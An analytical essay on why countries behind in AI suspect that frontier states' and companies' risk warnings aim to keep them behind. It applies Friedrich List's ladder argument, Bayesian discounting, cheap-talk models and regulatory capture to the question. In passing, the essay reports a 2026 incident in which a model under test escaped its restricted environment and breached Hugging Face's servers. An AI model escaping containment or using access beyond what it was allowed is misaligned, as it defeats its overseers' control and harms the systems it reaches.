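# Why countries behind in AI suspect that the leaders' risk warnings serve to keep them behind

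## The accusation that AI warnings protect the countries already ahead

Companies in the United States build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the starkest warnings that AI could end in catastrophe come from people who run or work for those companies. Some governments, officials and researchers in countries that are behind distrust the warnings for that reason. They argue that if fear leads the world to slow AI development, the leading countries will keep their lead. This kind of accusation has an old name, "kicking away the ladder", from a nineteenth-century dispute about tariffs.

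### The ladder in trade policy

In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), the German economist Friedrich List accused Britain of urging free trade on other countries after protecting its own industries. Britain had shielded its manufacturers with import duties and its shipping with navigation laws until no other country could compete. Its statesmen then took up Adam Smith's case for free trade. List wrote that anyone who has reached the top "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up", so that nobody can follow.

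List accused Britain of deliberate deceit. He claimed that in Smith's day it began hiding its real policy behind talk of the good of all nations, so that foreigners would not copy it. As evidence, he pointed out that in the 1820s the ministers George Canning and William Huskisson urged free trade on France and the United States while Britain kept out foreign grain. Huskisson did cut some duties, but by List's figures foreign silk makers still paid 50 to 70 per cent when List was writing.

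Canning travelled to Paris to win over the French minister Villèle. As List tells it, Villèle replied that more foreign competition suited an industry as advanced as England's, but that French manufacturers still needed protection, and that France would follow England's example once its own industry was ready. Villèle could reject the advice without calling Canning a liar, because the two countries were at different stages of industrial development.

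List wanted protection for German industry, and accusing Britain helped his case. In disputes like this, the accuser usually has an interest too.

Ha-Joon Chang, an economist at Cambridge, revived the charge in his 2002 book *Kicking Away the Ladder*. In an article summarising the book, Chang (2002) argued that almost all of today's rich countries used tariffs and subsidies while they were growing rich. Britain did so most heavily between 1721 and about 1860. The United States was the most protected economy in the world from the Civil War to the Second World War, and began promoting free trade only after it had become the leading economy. Chang was criticising the "Washington Consensus", which Irwin (2004), in a review of the book, described as the standard set of policy recommendations for poor countries.

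Chang infers from this record that rich countries must be trying to kick the ladder away, since they recommend what they did not do themselves. That inference is too quick, because they might simply have misread their own history. Chang's article suggests as much. It describes advisers with an absolute belief in their own recipe, and ends by regretting that rich countries cannot see how they too would gain if poorer ones grew faster. The advisers he describes are therefore sincere, unlike those List described. Either way, the countries behind lose a means of catching up, which helps explain why the accusation persists despite good evidence that the leaders are sincere.

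The image fits AI imperfectly. A German tariff put nobody in Britain in danger, whereas the AI warning concerns harm that would reach everyone, including the speaker. Evidence of the speaker's bad faith therefore does less to discredit the warning than it did in List's case. But Germany could raise a tariff without asking Britain, while a country that wants to train advanced AI needs chips that the leader and its allies can refuse to sell.

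### The AI dispute and its vocabulary

A frontier state is a country whose companies build the most capable AI models, above all the United States. A lagging state is a country without models at that level. Lagging states differ widely. China is only months behind, and President Donald Trump put the American lead at about a year, as Business Standard reported in *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Most countries have no frontier developer at all, partly because of the cost. Brookings, in *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest training runs could cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

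The danger at the centre of the dispute is loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) worry about this because nobody can fully understand or guide how a neural network reaches a decision, developers keep building anyway, and the systems' abilities increasingly resemble human ones. They think the risk is highest in systems that outperform the best humans at demanding tasks, can make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic position.

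Three further terms name things that leaders might restrict.

Export controls are government limits on selling a technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A country that cannot buy enough chips falls behind even if nobody forbids its research. The Associated Press reports in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wants Washington to keep these controls on China so that the United States holds its lead.

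An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. Downloading one is the cheapest way for a state that cannot pay for a training run to obtain a model. Open release also worries safety researchers, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copies. Chinese companies are major suppliers of open-weight models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), cites figures from the model-hosting company Hugging Face showing that Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads on its platform.

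Distillation is training one model on another's outputs, which lets a weaker laboratory gain some of a stronger one's abilities at lower cost. Amodei has asked for tougher measures against it. A lagging state could reply, citing Chang's history, that Switzerland had no patent law until 1907 and the Netherlands had none from 1869 to 1912, so both were free to copy foreign inventions.

### The argument in four steps

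Put as premises and a conclusion, the AI version of the charge runs as follows.

1. Leaders gain if followers slow down.
2. Leaders issue the warnings.
3. The remedies bind followers more than leaders.
4. Therefore the warnings deserve little weight.

The Global Times published a version of this accusation in September 2026, after the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the front-runners wanted to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian, of Fudan University, said that established companies can absorb the cost of safety tests and outside audits, but later entrants would struggle to.

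Whether the third premise holds depends on the remedy. Chip controls fit it fully, since they restrict only the countries that cannot buy. Audits formally apply to everyone and burden small companies more, as Liu says. A ceiling on the most capable models has the opposite effect, because it stops the leader first and lets everyone else keep advancing until they reach it. Trump's complaint about restraint concerns this last effect. He wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and that only China was happy about it, as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Trump thus accuses the advocates of caution of helping the country behind, while Chinese analysts accuse them of helping the country ahead. Both accusations could be right only if they concern different rules.

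Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A company that sells fire doors has an interest in talking about fires, but the building may still catch fire. The argument needs a further premise about what the leaders would say if there were no danger. If they would mostly keep quiet, their warnings are evidence of danger despite their interest, and economists have formal models of how much. If they would issue the same warnings either way, the warnings are not evidence of danger, but they give no reason to think the danger is small either, so the listener has to look for other evidence.

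### Three claims under one name

People who suspect ladder-kicking in AI make at least three different claims, and only one of them denies the danger.

The disbelief claim is that someone has invented or exaggerated the danger. In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, Atal Ahmadzai (2026) accuses AI companies, rather than states, of "a calculated campaign of fearmongering". He argues that companies shift the blame for their failures onto software by describing it as an agent with its own intentions. His main example is a July 2026 incident in which a model that OpenAI was testing escaped a restricted environment and breached Hugging Face's servers. Ahmadzai attributes this to human failings such as flawed protocols, excessive ambition and weak regulation. He may well be right about who is responsible, but the example does little to show that the danger is made up, because the model still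 got past its restrictions, even if people had designed them badly.

People who make the unfair-remedy claim accept that the danger is real but say that the proposed remedy burdens the countries that are behind. The Global Times grants that there are "legitimate safety concerns" about AI but attacks the American companies' proposals as a way to preserve dominance. In the same newspaper, Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites Chinese experts who say that crowning a winner would not make shared AI risks any less real. A negotiator can try to meet this sort of objection, which was also Villèle's, by changing the terms, for example through benefit sharing, in which countries that accept limits receive access to computing power, models, money or training in return.

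The wrong-priority claim is that the warning draws attention away from harms and needs that matter more to poorer countries. Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, list several: autonomous weapons used in Libya, chatbots taking over call-centre work in the Philippines, mining and electronic waste. They hold that these hazards already match the imagined ones in magnitude and moral significance, and that far-off apocalypses "distract from the real military, economic and environmental hazards". They don't argue that a superintelligent machine would be safe, only that it should rank lower as a concern, and that ranking depends on the danger being far off. According to Business Standard, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Readers who take that estimate seriously will find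 the ranking harder to defend than those who think Anthropic's staff exaggerate, so the wrong-priority claim can end up depending on the disbelief claim.

The claim that safety is the wrong priority also has an economic version. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, from Brookings, describes an implicit narrative that putting safety first delays adoption and keeps poorer countries from the full economic benefits. Brookings disputes this trade-off, but the fear behind the narrative is easy to understand.

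The ladder image can also support the case for going slower. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) describes a "development ladder" on which poor countries climb from cheap manufacturing to more valuable exports, and argues that automation could remove the lower rungs. India's outsourcing industry might lose around half a million jobs in three years. If so, a slower frontier would give such countries more time, so they have reasons to welcome the warnings as well as to suspect them. But they lack the leverage of states with a real share of the AI industry, which can tax or redirect the gains to support displaced workers. Without such a share, they may have little to redistribute.

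### Posture, sincere belief and motivated belief

People who voice these claims may not believe them. Their suspicion is a posture if they voice it for bargaining advantage and don't hold it, or hold it more weakly than they say. A diplomat who privately thinks the danger is real, for example, might question it in public to get better terms for signing an agreement. Suspicion counts as a sincere belief when its holders also express it in private and act on it. A motivated belief is also sincere, but its holder came to it partly because it was convenient.

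Public speeches cannot distinguish among the three. Private records and decisions that require sacrifice can expose a posture, since someone who only pretends to dismiss the danger will tend to behave as if it were real. They help much less in detecting motivated belief, because a person who has talked himself into something repeats it in private and acts on it in good faith. A better sign of motivated belief is an uneven standard of proof, as when an official dismisses an American company's warnings as self-serving but accepts a domestic company's reassurances without question.

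The same test applies to the leaders. List thought British free-traders were posturing, while the true believers Chang describes are closer to motivated belief. An AI executive could sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that the safest outcome is one in which his own country stays ahead. The second belief is very convenient for his company, whereas acting on the first would place demands on it.

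### Several speakers with different interests

The second premise, that "the leaders" issue the warnings, treats people who disagree as if they held one view. In September 2026 Trump, the most prominent voice in the frontier state, said he had no concerns about human extinction from AI, as Business Standard reported. A few days later he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Official silence about safety predates his remarks. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that a 2025 statement on AI by the Group of Seven rich democracies never uses the word "safety". Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, by contrast, has suggested that he worries about extinction, according to *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (Lynch, 2026).

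Companies disagree as well. ABC News named Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among the technology leaders asking for more government oversight. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown. Huang sells chips to people who want to build faster, so his reassurance deserves the same scrutiny as the others' alarm. It is also unclear whether regulation would help or hurt the AI companies. Trump ridiculed their leaders by asking when any industry had called for regulation that would drive it "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to insult their business sense, but his question is also a fair objection to the first premise. Liu would answer that big companies can survive regulation that puts small ones out of business.

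Some people who warn about AI risk have a less obvious interest in doing so. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Abungu and colleagues, who study AI risk with the Global South in view, call the concern about misaligned AI "well-grounded". Abungu is affiliated with Strathmore University in Nairobi as well as with Cambridge, and it is difficult to see what the group would gain from a permanent American lead. A sceptic can reply that they belong to the same research community as the people giving the warnings, but that is a weaker objection than pointing to a financial stake, and it would rule out nearly anyone who had studied the question.

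### Why rivals need to believe each other's fear

Much of the hope for restraint between the United States and China rests on the possibility that both might fear losing control of AI. If both governments thought that a system beyond their control would ruin its builder along with everyone else, both would have a reason to hold back. Unlike in nuclear deterrence, where each side fears an attack by the other, each would fear the system it was building itself.

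If Beijing thinks Washington is feigning its fear of AI, an American proposal to slow down together looks like an attempt to make China slow down alone, and the sensible reply is to speed up. Washington sees the acceleration, concludes that Beijing is not afraid, and speeds up too. This can happen even if Chinese officials have studied the evidence and believe AI is dangerous, since a state that is frightened of AI may be more frightened of a rival that is not. The other side's sincerity would stop mattering only if each side were convinced that winning the race would itself be fatal. Inspections could reduce the need for trust, but the two governments would first have to want an agreement.

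At present, Americans are more divided about the dangers of AI than insincere about them. Altman has said that his company needs the government's help "for international coordination". But in October 2026 the government announced a task force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as ABC News reported in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). An official in Beijing who doubts that Washington is afraid of AI can cite the president's own statements instead of inferring hidden motives.

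Suspicion in countries with no frontier developer matters too, although less directly. Abungu and colleagues argue that such countries could host the data centres or supercomputers on which someone trains a dangerous model, and that people there could adapt a powerful open-weight one. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme when they wrote. These countries also help write international rules, and Abungu and colleagues think the story a country adopts about a technology affects the content of those rules. They cite poorer countries' arguments in climate negotiations that a low-carbon transition would hold back growth, and in debates over drug patents that public health should come first. They ask what would happen if the same countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development.

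## Theory: how far an interested warning should be discounted

An official who concludes that a speaker gains from alarm still has to decide how worried to be. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, how much the warning should change the official's estimate of the danger depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give it if the danger is real than if it is not.

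### A worked example

Suppose an official in a lagging state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI is gravely dangerous, and expects the leaders to warn with probability 0.9 if it is. (These numbers, like the others below, are illustrative.) In 1,000 cases that look alike to the official, the danger would be grave in 100, and the leaders would warn in 90 of those. How much a warning should raise the official's estimate of the danger then depends on how often the leaders would raise a false alarm in the other 900.

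If the leaders have no stake and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, they give 90 false warnings in those 900 cases, alongside 90 true ones. Half of all warnings are then true, so a warning should raise the official's belief from 10 to 50 per cent. If the leaders gain from alarm and would raise a false one 80 per cent of the time, they give 720 false warnings. Then 90 warnings in 810 are true, and the official's belief should rise to 11 per cent. An official who thinks the two kinds of leader equally likely should expect 405 false warnings, so a warning should raise their belief to 18 per cent.

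The self-interested leader's warning is nearly worthless as evidence of danger, but it is not evidence against danger either. The official started at 10 per cent and is still at about 10 per cent. To go lower, the official would need some reason to think that leaders warn more often when there is no danger than when there is. That could happen if a company with a dangerous product kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, while a company with a harmless one called it dangerous to impress investors. But this claim about how companies behave needs its own evidence. A leader's wish to stay ahead is not such evidence, because the leader has that wish whether or not AI is dangerous. Suspicion of motive alone therefore does not support the disbelief claim.

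Learning of the leader's interest can justify a large drop in belief. An official who started at 10 per cent and rose to 50 by taking the warning at face value should fall to 11 after learning of that interest. The drop may feel like finding out that the danger was invented, but the official has only lost a reason to believe in it. If earlier statements by the same companies helped to produce the original 10 per cent, that figure should come down too. The safest starting point is evidence that does not rest on the companies' word, such as experiments that outsiders can repeat.

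Further warnings from self-interested leaders add little. In this example it would take 19 such leaders, each judging independently, to match one disinterested leader, and companies that share an interest hardly judge independently. An employee who gives up a job over the risk, as Jacob Coxon did, may reasonably count for more than a joint statement by chief executives. By the same arithmetic, a chipmaker who would call the risks overblown whether or not they were also leaves the official's estimate near 10 per cent.

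The warning should also change the official's opinion of the leader. Self-interested leaders warn far more often than honest ones, so an official who began at even odds on the leader's motives should now think it 82 per cent likely that this one is self-interested. If the official had begun with a 50 per cent belief in the danger, the likelihood of self-interest would be only 63 per cent, because a true warning would be less surprising. Two people can therefore reason soundly from the same warning and reach quite different views of the leader.

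What a government should do also depends on costs. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country 50 times as much as a precaution that would certainly prevent it. The precaution is then worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 2 per cent, so it is worth taking whether the official puts that chance at 11 per cent or 50. If the same precaution costs a lagging state ten times as much, because it has to give up growth that the leader has already enjoyed, its threshold rises to 20 per cent. The two governments could then agree that the chance is 18 per cent but disagree about the precaution, and both would be right about their own interests. The unfair-remedy claim can therefore be sound even when nobody disputes the danger.

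### Cheap talk

The example treats the rate of false alarms as fixed. In practice a leader chooses words knowing that the listener is suspicious, and the listener knows the leader is doing this. Economists study this with models of cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that the receiver cannot check. The founding paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), proved that an informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. The sender can convey more when their interests are closer.

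The simplest version of the model gives exact numbers. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) derives it for a regional manager advising headquarters, but the mathematics also applies to AI. Let the severity of the danger be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the leader knows this number. The follower chooses a level of restraint and wants it to equal the danger. The leader wants it to exceed the danger by an amount *b*, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the restraint chosen and the restraint it wanted.

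Exact reports cannot stay honest here. If the follower believed every figure, a leader with *b* = 0.1 who saw a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5, and the follower would soon stop believing exact figures. Vague statements can remain credible, because a leader who exaggerates must then claim a higher range, which may push the follower further than the leader wants.

The ranges follow from what the leader would do at a boundary between two of them. A follower who hears only a range does best to choose its midpoint. A leader who sees a danger exactly on the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise the boundary would shift. The restraint that leader wants, which is the boundary plus *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* ranges and their lengths add up to 1, the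 lowest has length 1/*N* − 2(*N* − 1)*b*. That length has to be positive, so *N* messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.1, two messages pass the test (0.4 is less than 1) and three fail it (1.2 is more). The leader can say "low", meaning from 0 to 0.3 (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3), or "high", meaning from 0.3 to 1. The follower responds to "low" with restraint of 0.15 and to "high" with restraint of 0.65. A leader who sees exactly 0.3 wants restraint of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

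Though crude, the two messages remove 63 per cent of the follower's average squared error, by Jain and Roy's formula for the value of advice. A leader who wants more restraint than the follower does can give fairly precise reassurance, but its alarm could mean anything from a moderate problem to the end of the world. A follower who hears "high" should therefore believe that there is a problem but remain unsure of its size.

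Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two messages fail the test, and the follower learns nothing from what the speaker says. As in the Bayesian example, the follower then returns to its best guess before anyone spoke, which here is restraint of 0.5. Ignoring a biased speaker gives it no reason to choose zero.

Talk can fail even when the bias is small. Economists call an outcome "babbling" when the sender's words are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them. Jain and Roy point out that babbling is always a possible equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If Beijing ignores everything American companies say about danger, the companies have no reason to choose their words carefully for Beijing, and Beijing is then right to ignore them. Both sides would do better in the most informative equilibrium, which is one reason to expect them to look for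 it, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will find it.

Applied to AI, the model assumes that the leader knows how grave the danger is, which no one does, and that the follower knows the size of the leader's bias. It also assumes that the leader wants only a limited amount of extra restraint. That last assumption matters most, and Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows what happens without it. He asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, and answers that states have incentives to misrepresent their intentions. In his model, one state decides how much territory to seize, and the other can first announce what it would fight for. Whatever its true resolve, the second state will make the announcement that leads to the smallest seizure, and because the first state knows this, it learns nothing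 from the announcement.

A frontier state that wants its rival to slow down as much as possible, whether or not AI is dangerous, is like Fearon's second state, so its warnings carry no information for that rival. A frontier state that also wants customers and prosperous allies has some reason not to scare them more than the facts justify, so it is closer to the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model. The United States is probably closer to the first position with China and to the second with India or Kenya. If so, the same American warning deserves more weight in India or Kenya than in China.

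The size of the bias can also change with events. In Jain and Roy's example, the manager gains from running a larger division, especially when demand is strong. A public forecast of strong demand therefore makes her less believable about local suppliers, even though it contains no information about them. News that AI will bring its owners great wealth or military power may well have the same effect on a leader's warnings. Jain and Roy also find that the most valuable news under cheap talk removes the conflict of interest, since this restores full communication. An agreement that bound the leader as tightly as the followers might therefore make the leader's warnings more credible, even before anyone learned anything new about AI. Laboratory subjects do not behave exactly as the model predicts, but the connection between shared interests and credible talk does not depend on exact numbers.

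### Statements that others can check, and acts that cost something

Some of a company's claims about danger can be checked, which makes them more than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. An executive's opinion that AI might kill everyone is cheap talk, but a report that a model broke into Hugging Face's servers is closer to disclosure, because Hugging Face could check its own servers. Such reports can still mislead through selection. A company that wanted to alarm followers could publish every frightening test result and withhold the unremarkable ones, so a follower should ask how many tests the company ran as well as what the results were.

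Costly signals can also make an interested warning credible. Fearon lists five methods that states use to make their announcements believable: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops abroad, and making it politically damaging at home for leaders to back down. Economists also study senders who waste money in public. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik 2005) builds on work by Austen-Smith and Banks on how such waste can allow equilibria that talk alone cannot support. In all these cases, the signal works only if a sender with nothing to report would usually not send it.

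The obvious costly signal for an AI leader is to stop. Suppose a leading company would pause its most advanced work with probability 0.6 if the danger were grave and 0.05 if it were not. In the 1,000 cases, it would pause in 60 of the dangerous ones and 45 of the rest, so seeing a pause raises an observer's belief that the danger is grave from 10 per cent to 57. That is a larger rise than the disinterested leader's warning produced. Seeing no pause lowers the belief to about 4 per cent.

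Sceptics often argue that the companies would pause if they really believed their own warnings. The argument has some force, but less than it seems, because a company may keep building a technology it fears if it expects a less careful rival to build it anyway. If competition cuts the probability that a company would pause when the danger is real from 0.6 to 0.1, its failure to pause lowers belief in the danger only from 10 per cent to 9.5. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether "we would stop if others did" is an honest explanation or an excuse. An offer to stop together, with inspections, would test it at less risk to the company than stopping alone.

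Limits that fall only on followers are weak evidence that AI is dangerous. A leader would like its rivals to have fewer advanced chips even if AI were harmless, and followers already know this. Suppose a leader would impose export controls with probability 0.7 if the danger is grave and 0.6 if it is not. A follower that put the chance of grave danger at 10 per cent before seeing the controls should raise it only to about 11 per cent afterwards. The controls do cost chipmakers some sales, but a government that wanted only a strategic lead might accept that loss too.

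Even a very costly signal shows only that the sender believes what it says. A company could shut itself down out of sincere fear and still be wrong. To decide whether a sincere warning is true, outsiders also have to judge how well the company's staff understand the systems they build.

### Why a self-serving remedy can answer a real danger

A remedy that helps its sponsor looks suspicious, and economists have good accounts of how such remedies come about. The best-known is by the American economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a government body, to review proposed regulations, and he expected to teach the regulators some economics. Yandle (1983) recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would abolish them.

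Yandle's explanation uses laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, which gives the laws a respectable public case. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove the legal competition for a day. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* reports that others have applied the idea to antitrust and to the North American Free Trade Agreement. According to Wikipedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle and Buck also extended it from companies to nations, which they saw seeking advantages over rivals in the dispute over the Kyoto climate agreement.

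Yandle has also applied it to AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the United States Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle allowed that the appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?") but argued that it also made Altman a potential bootlegger, since his company would help to set standards for everyone else. Washington has since moved partly in that direction. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes licensing requirements, threats of export controls, and government approval of the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic before wide release.

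One person can be both Baptist and bootlegger, and the two groups need not conspire. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, observes that such alliances "need not be cynical". Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes and lasts, and he never needed to decide whether alcohol was harmful. He wrote that such ventures succeed best when there is an "overarching public concern". A bootlegger is therefore better off citing a danger that people already take seriously, and they may take it seriously because it is real. Finding a bootlegger behind a proposal does not show that the Baptists are wrong.

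Antitrust economics offers a similar account of how a company can profit from a rule it has to obey. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare two ways for a dominant firm to hurt its competitors. It can cut prices below cost, which loses it money at once in the hope of raising prices later. Or it can raise its competitors' costs, which can pay immediately even if none of them closes, because rivals with higher costs produce less and the market price goes up. They note that a compulsory product standard might shut out rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm that wants it. Yandle gives a medieval example in which London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match the London dimensions.

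Raising rivals' costs benefits a dominant firm if it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. Suppose a safety test adds $1 to the leader's cost per unit, and adds enough to its rivals' costs to push the market price up by $4. The leader then earns $3 more on each unit, so its profit rises even if it sells no more than before. If customers can easily switch to something else, the price cannot rise much and the strategy fails. In AI, free open-weight models from companies not subject to the test would probably keep the price down in this way.

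A burden that a company accepts is a costly signal of sincerity only if the company is worse off after counting what it gains from its rivals' difficulties. Paying for audits does not by itself meet this condition, because the audits may cost competitors more. A pause that lets competitors catch up would clearly meet it, but a licence that the company already qualifies for may not.

The strength of the accusation also depends on whom the rule binds. A licensing law inside the United States raises costs for American start-ups but does little to a laboratory in Shanghai that sells elsewhere. Yandle expected that if the large companies formed a comfortable cartel with their regulators, the countries and firms that stayed outside would become the main source of new AI. Such a cartel would help lagging countries rather than hold them back. An accusation on behalf of a lagging state is therefore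 stronger when it concerns export controls or an international rule than when it concerns domestic licensing.

The most pessimistic view of regulation draws on the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler (1971) treated regulation as something that industries and occupations demand and politicians supply, and tried to explain why fairly small groups get it. His central claim was that industries obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. A lagging state could fear that companies would capture an international AI agency in the same way, particularly if the agency had to borrow its experts from the companies it supervised.

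Stigler's argument is persuasive enough that readers can take it too far. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) cautions that regulation sometimes does more harm than the problem it is meant to fix, but not always. For example, a captured air-safety agency could still prevent crashes even if it made passengers pay too much.

Self-interest does affect which remedy a leader chooses. Among measures that would reduce the danger equally, a leader will tend to favour the one that hurts its rivals most. A suspicious government can therefore usefully ask whether another measure would give the same protection with less harm to followers. In a case Yandle describes, regulators made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, when a single target for each plant would have controlled pollution equally well for much less money. A lagging state that can name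 such an alternative has a strong objection to the leader's proposal, and if the leader rejects the alternative without a good reason, the state has more reason to be suspicious.

### Telling posture from belief

The same reasoning applies to the leaders' critics. A lagging state risks as little by denying the danger as a leader does by warning of it. Fearon describes states that exaggerate their willingness to fight to win concessions. A lagging government has a similar reason to exaggerate its doubts, because admitting fear weakens its position in negotiations over who pays for safety.

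In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguishes the goal of reaching an accurate conclusion from the goal of reaching a particular one. People with the second goal look for a justification that would persuade an impartial observer, but they search their memories selectively without noticing. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from other psychologists. For example, a student who wants to expect success remembers past successes more readily than failures. People generally give up the preferred conclusion if the evidence against it is strong enough.

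The ladder-kicking accusation suits this process because it is usually at least partly true. The leaders do gain when others are cautious, and anyone who looks for evidence of that will find plenty. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, models how wanting one conclusion can affect beliefs about something else, such as how biased a newspaper is. In the same way, an official who wants AI-led growth might become convinced that the people warning about AI are dishonest without ever examining the danger.

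As the Bayesian example showed, someone who honestly started with a low estimate of the danger should also become more suspicious of a person who warns of it, so distrust of an unwelcome warning doesn't prove motivated belief. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes an experiment that can distinguish motivated belief from honest updating. Thaler asked people for their median estimate of a quantity, the figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message from a source of unknown reliability saying that the figure was too high or that it was too low. By their own account both messages were equally likely to be true, so someone following Bayes' rule should trust both equally. On several political subjects, including immigration, crime and climate change, people's trust in the message depended on their politics. The equivalent for AI would be to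 ask officials for a median estimate of the danger and then compare how much they trust experts who put it higher with how much they trust experts who put it lower.

Researchers can seldom run that experiment on a government, so they have to rely on what governments write and do. Six kinds of evidence can help. In the table, "sincere belief" means belief that interest has not shaped.

| Test | Posture | Sincere belief | Motivated belief |
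|---|---|---|---|
| Private records | Officials concede in private what they deny in public | Private doubts match public ones and deal with the contrary evidence | Private doubts match public ones but pass over the contrary evidence |
| Conduct at home | Officials guard against a danger they call invented | Precautions fit the stated view | Precautions fit the stated view, and officials avoid inquiries that might upset it |
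| Change of view after catching up | The public line changes once it stops being useful | The view lasts until new evidence arrives | The view changes with the country's interests, and officials find new reasons for it |
| Response to offers | Objections disappear at the right price | Officials accept terms that meet the stated objection | Officials find new objections when an offer meets the old ones |
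| Views of the country's own experts | Officials accept expert advice privately and contradict it publicly | Officials follow independent experts even when the advice is unwelcome | Officials listen to the experts who agree with them |
| Willingness to bear costs | Officials drop the claim when it becomes expensive | Officials pay to act on it | Officials pay for a while, then find reasons to think again |

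Private records usually become public only decades later. Leaks come sooner, but the leaker chooses what to release. Officials who expect disclosure may also write for future readers, and one adviser's memo need not represent the government's view. Suppose an analyst starts by giving posture, sincere belief and motivated belief equal odds, and the chance of finding a memo that repeats the public doubts is 20 per cent under posture and 90 per cent under either kind of belief. Finding such a memo cuts the probability of posture to 10 per cent and raises sincere and motivated belief to 45 per cent each.

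A change of view after catching up can separate those two. If the same government later lost its doubts without any new evidence, and this was likely under posture or motivated belief (0.7 each) but not under sincere belief (0.2), the probabilities would become 66 per cent for motivated belief, 19 for sincere belief and 15 for posture. The United States did something like this when it began promoting free trade after becoming the leading economy. But catching up also brings knowledge, because a country that trains its own frontier models can watch them misbehave and may become worried with good reason. The analyst has to find out whether the view changed when the evidence arrived or when the country's ranking improved, and in AI both may happen in the same year.

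A government's conduct at home should be compared with the specific claim it makes. Paying for research on preventing loss of control seems inconsistent with calling the danger a fantasy, but it is consistent with the unfair-remedy claim, which doesn't deny the danger. The purpose of precautions also matters, because a state may regulate AI closely to control what its citizens read, and an outsider could mistake this for fear of the technology. Most lagging states have no advanced models to guard, so their lack of precautions is weak evidence of what they believe about the danger.

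Offers such as benefit sharing are the most practical test, because the leader can make one whenever it likes. The details of the reply are more informative than a yes or no. A negotiator who sincerely thinks the remedy is unfair should ask for equal limits, or for access that makes up for a specific loss, and should sign when the terms provide it. A refusal alone is ambiguous, because a posturing negotiator may turn down a good first offer in the hope of a better one, and a sincere one may refuse because the leader has broken promises before. Acceptance is ambiguous too, because a government that thinks the danger is imaginary might still take computing power in return for giving up a project it could never have afforded.

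A country's own experts matter because they often understand the technology better than its ministers and have less to gain from an American lead than Americans do. Fearon, drawing on the game theorist John Harsanyi, explains that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same conclusions. When they disagree, one side may know something the other does not, the subject may be too complex for either to analyse well, or emotion may have distorted someone's judgement. If a country's independent specialists share the leading countries' concern while its ministers dismiss it, ignorance becomes a less convincing explanation for the disagreement. But the experts may also be biased by training abroad or dependence on state funding. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they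 saw the evidence. A panel that knows from the start that it must publish its reasons is therefore a better guide than a professor whom a ministry asks to defend a settled policy.

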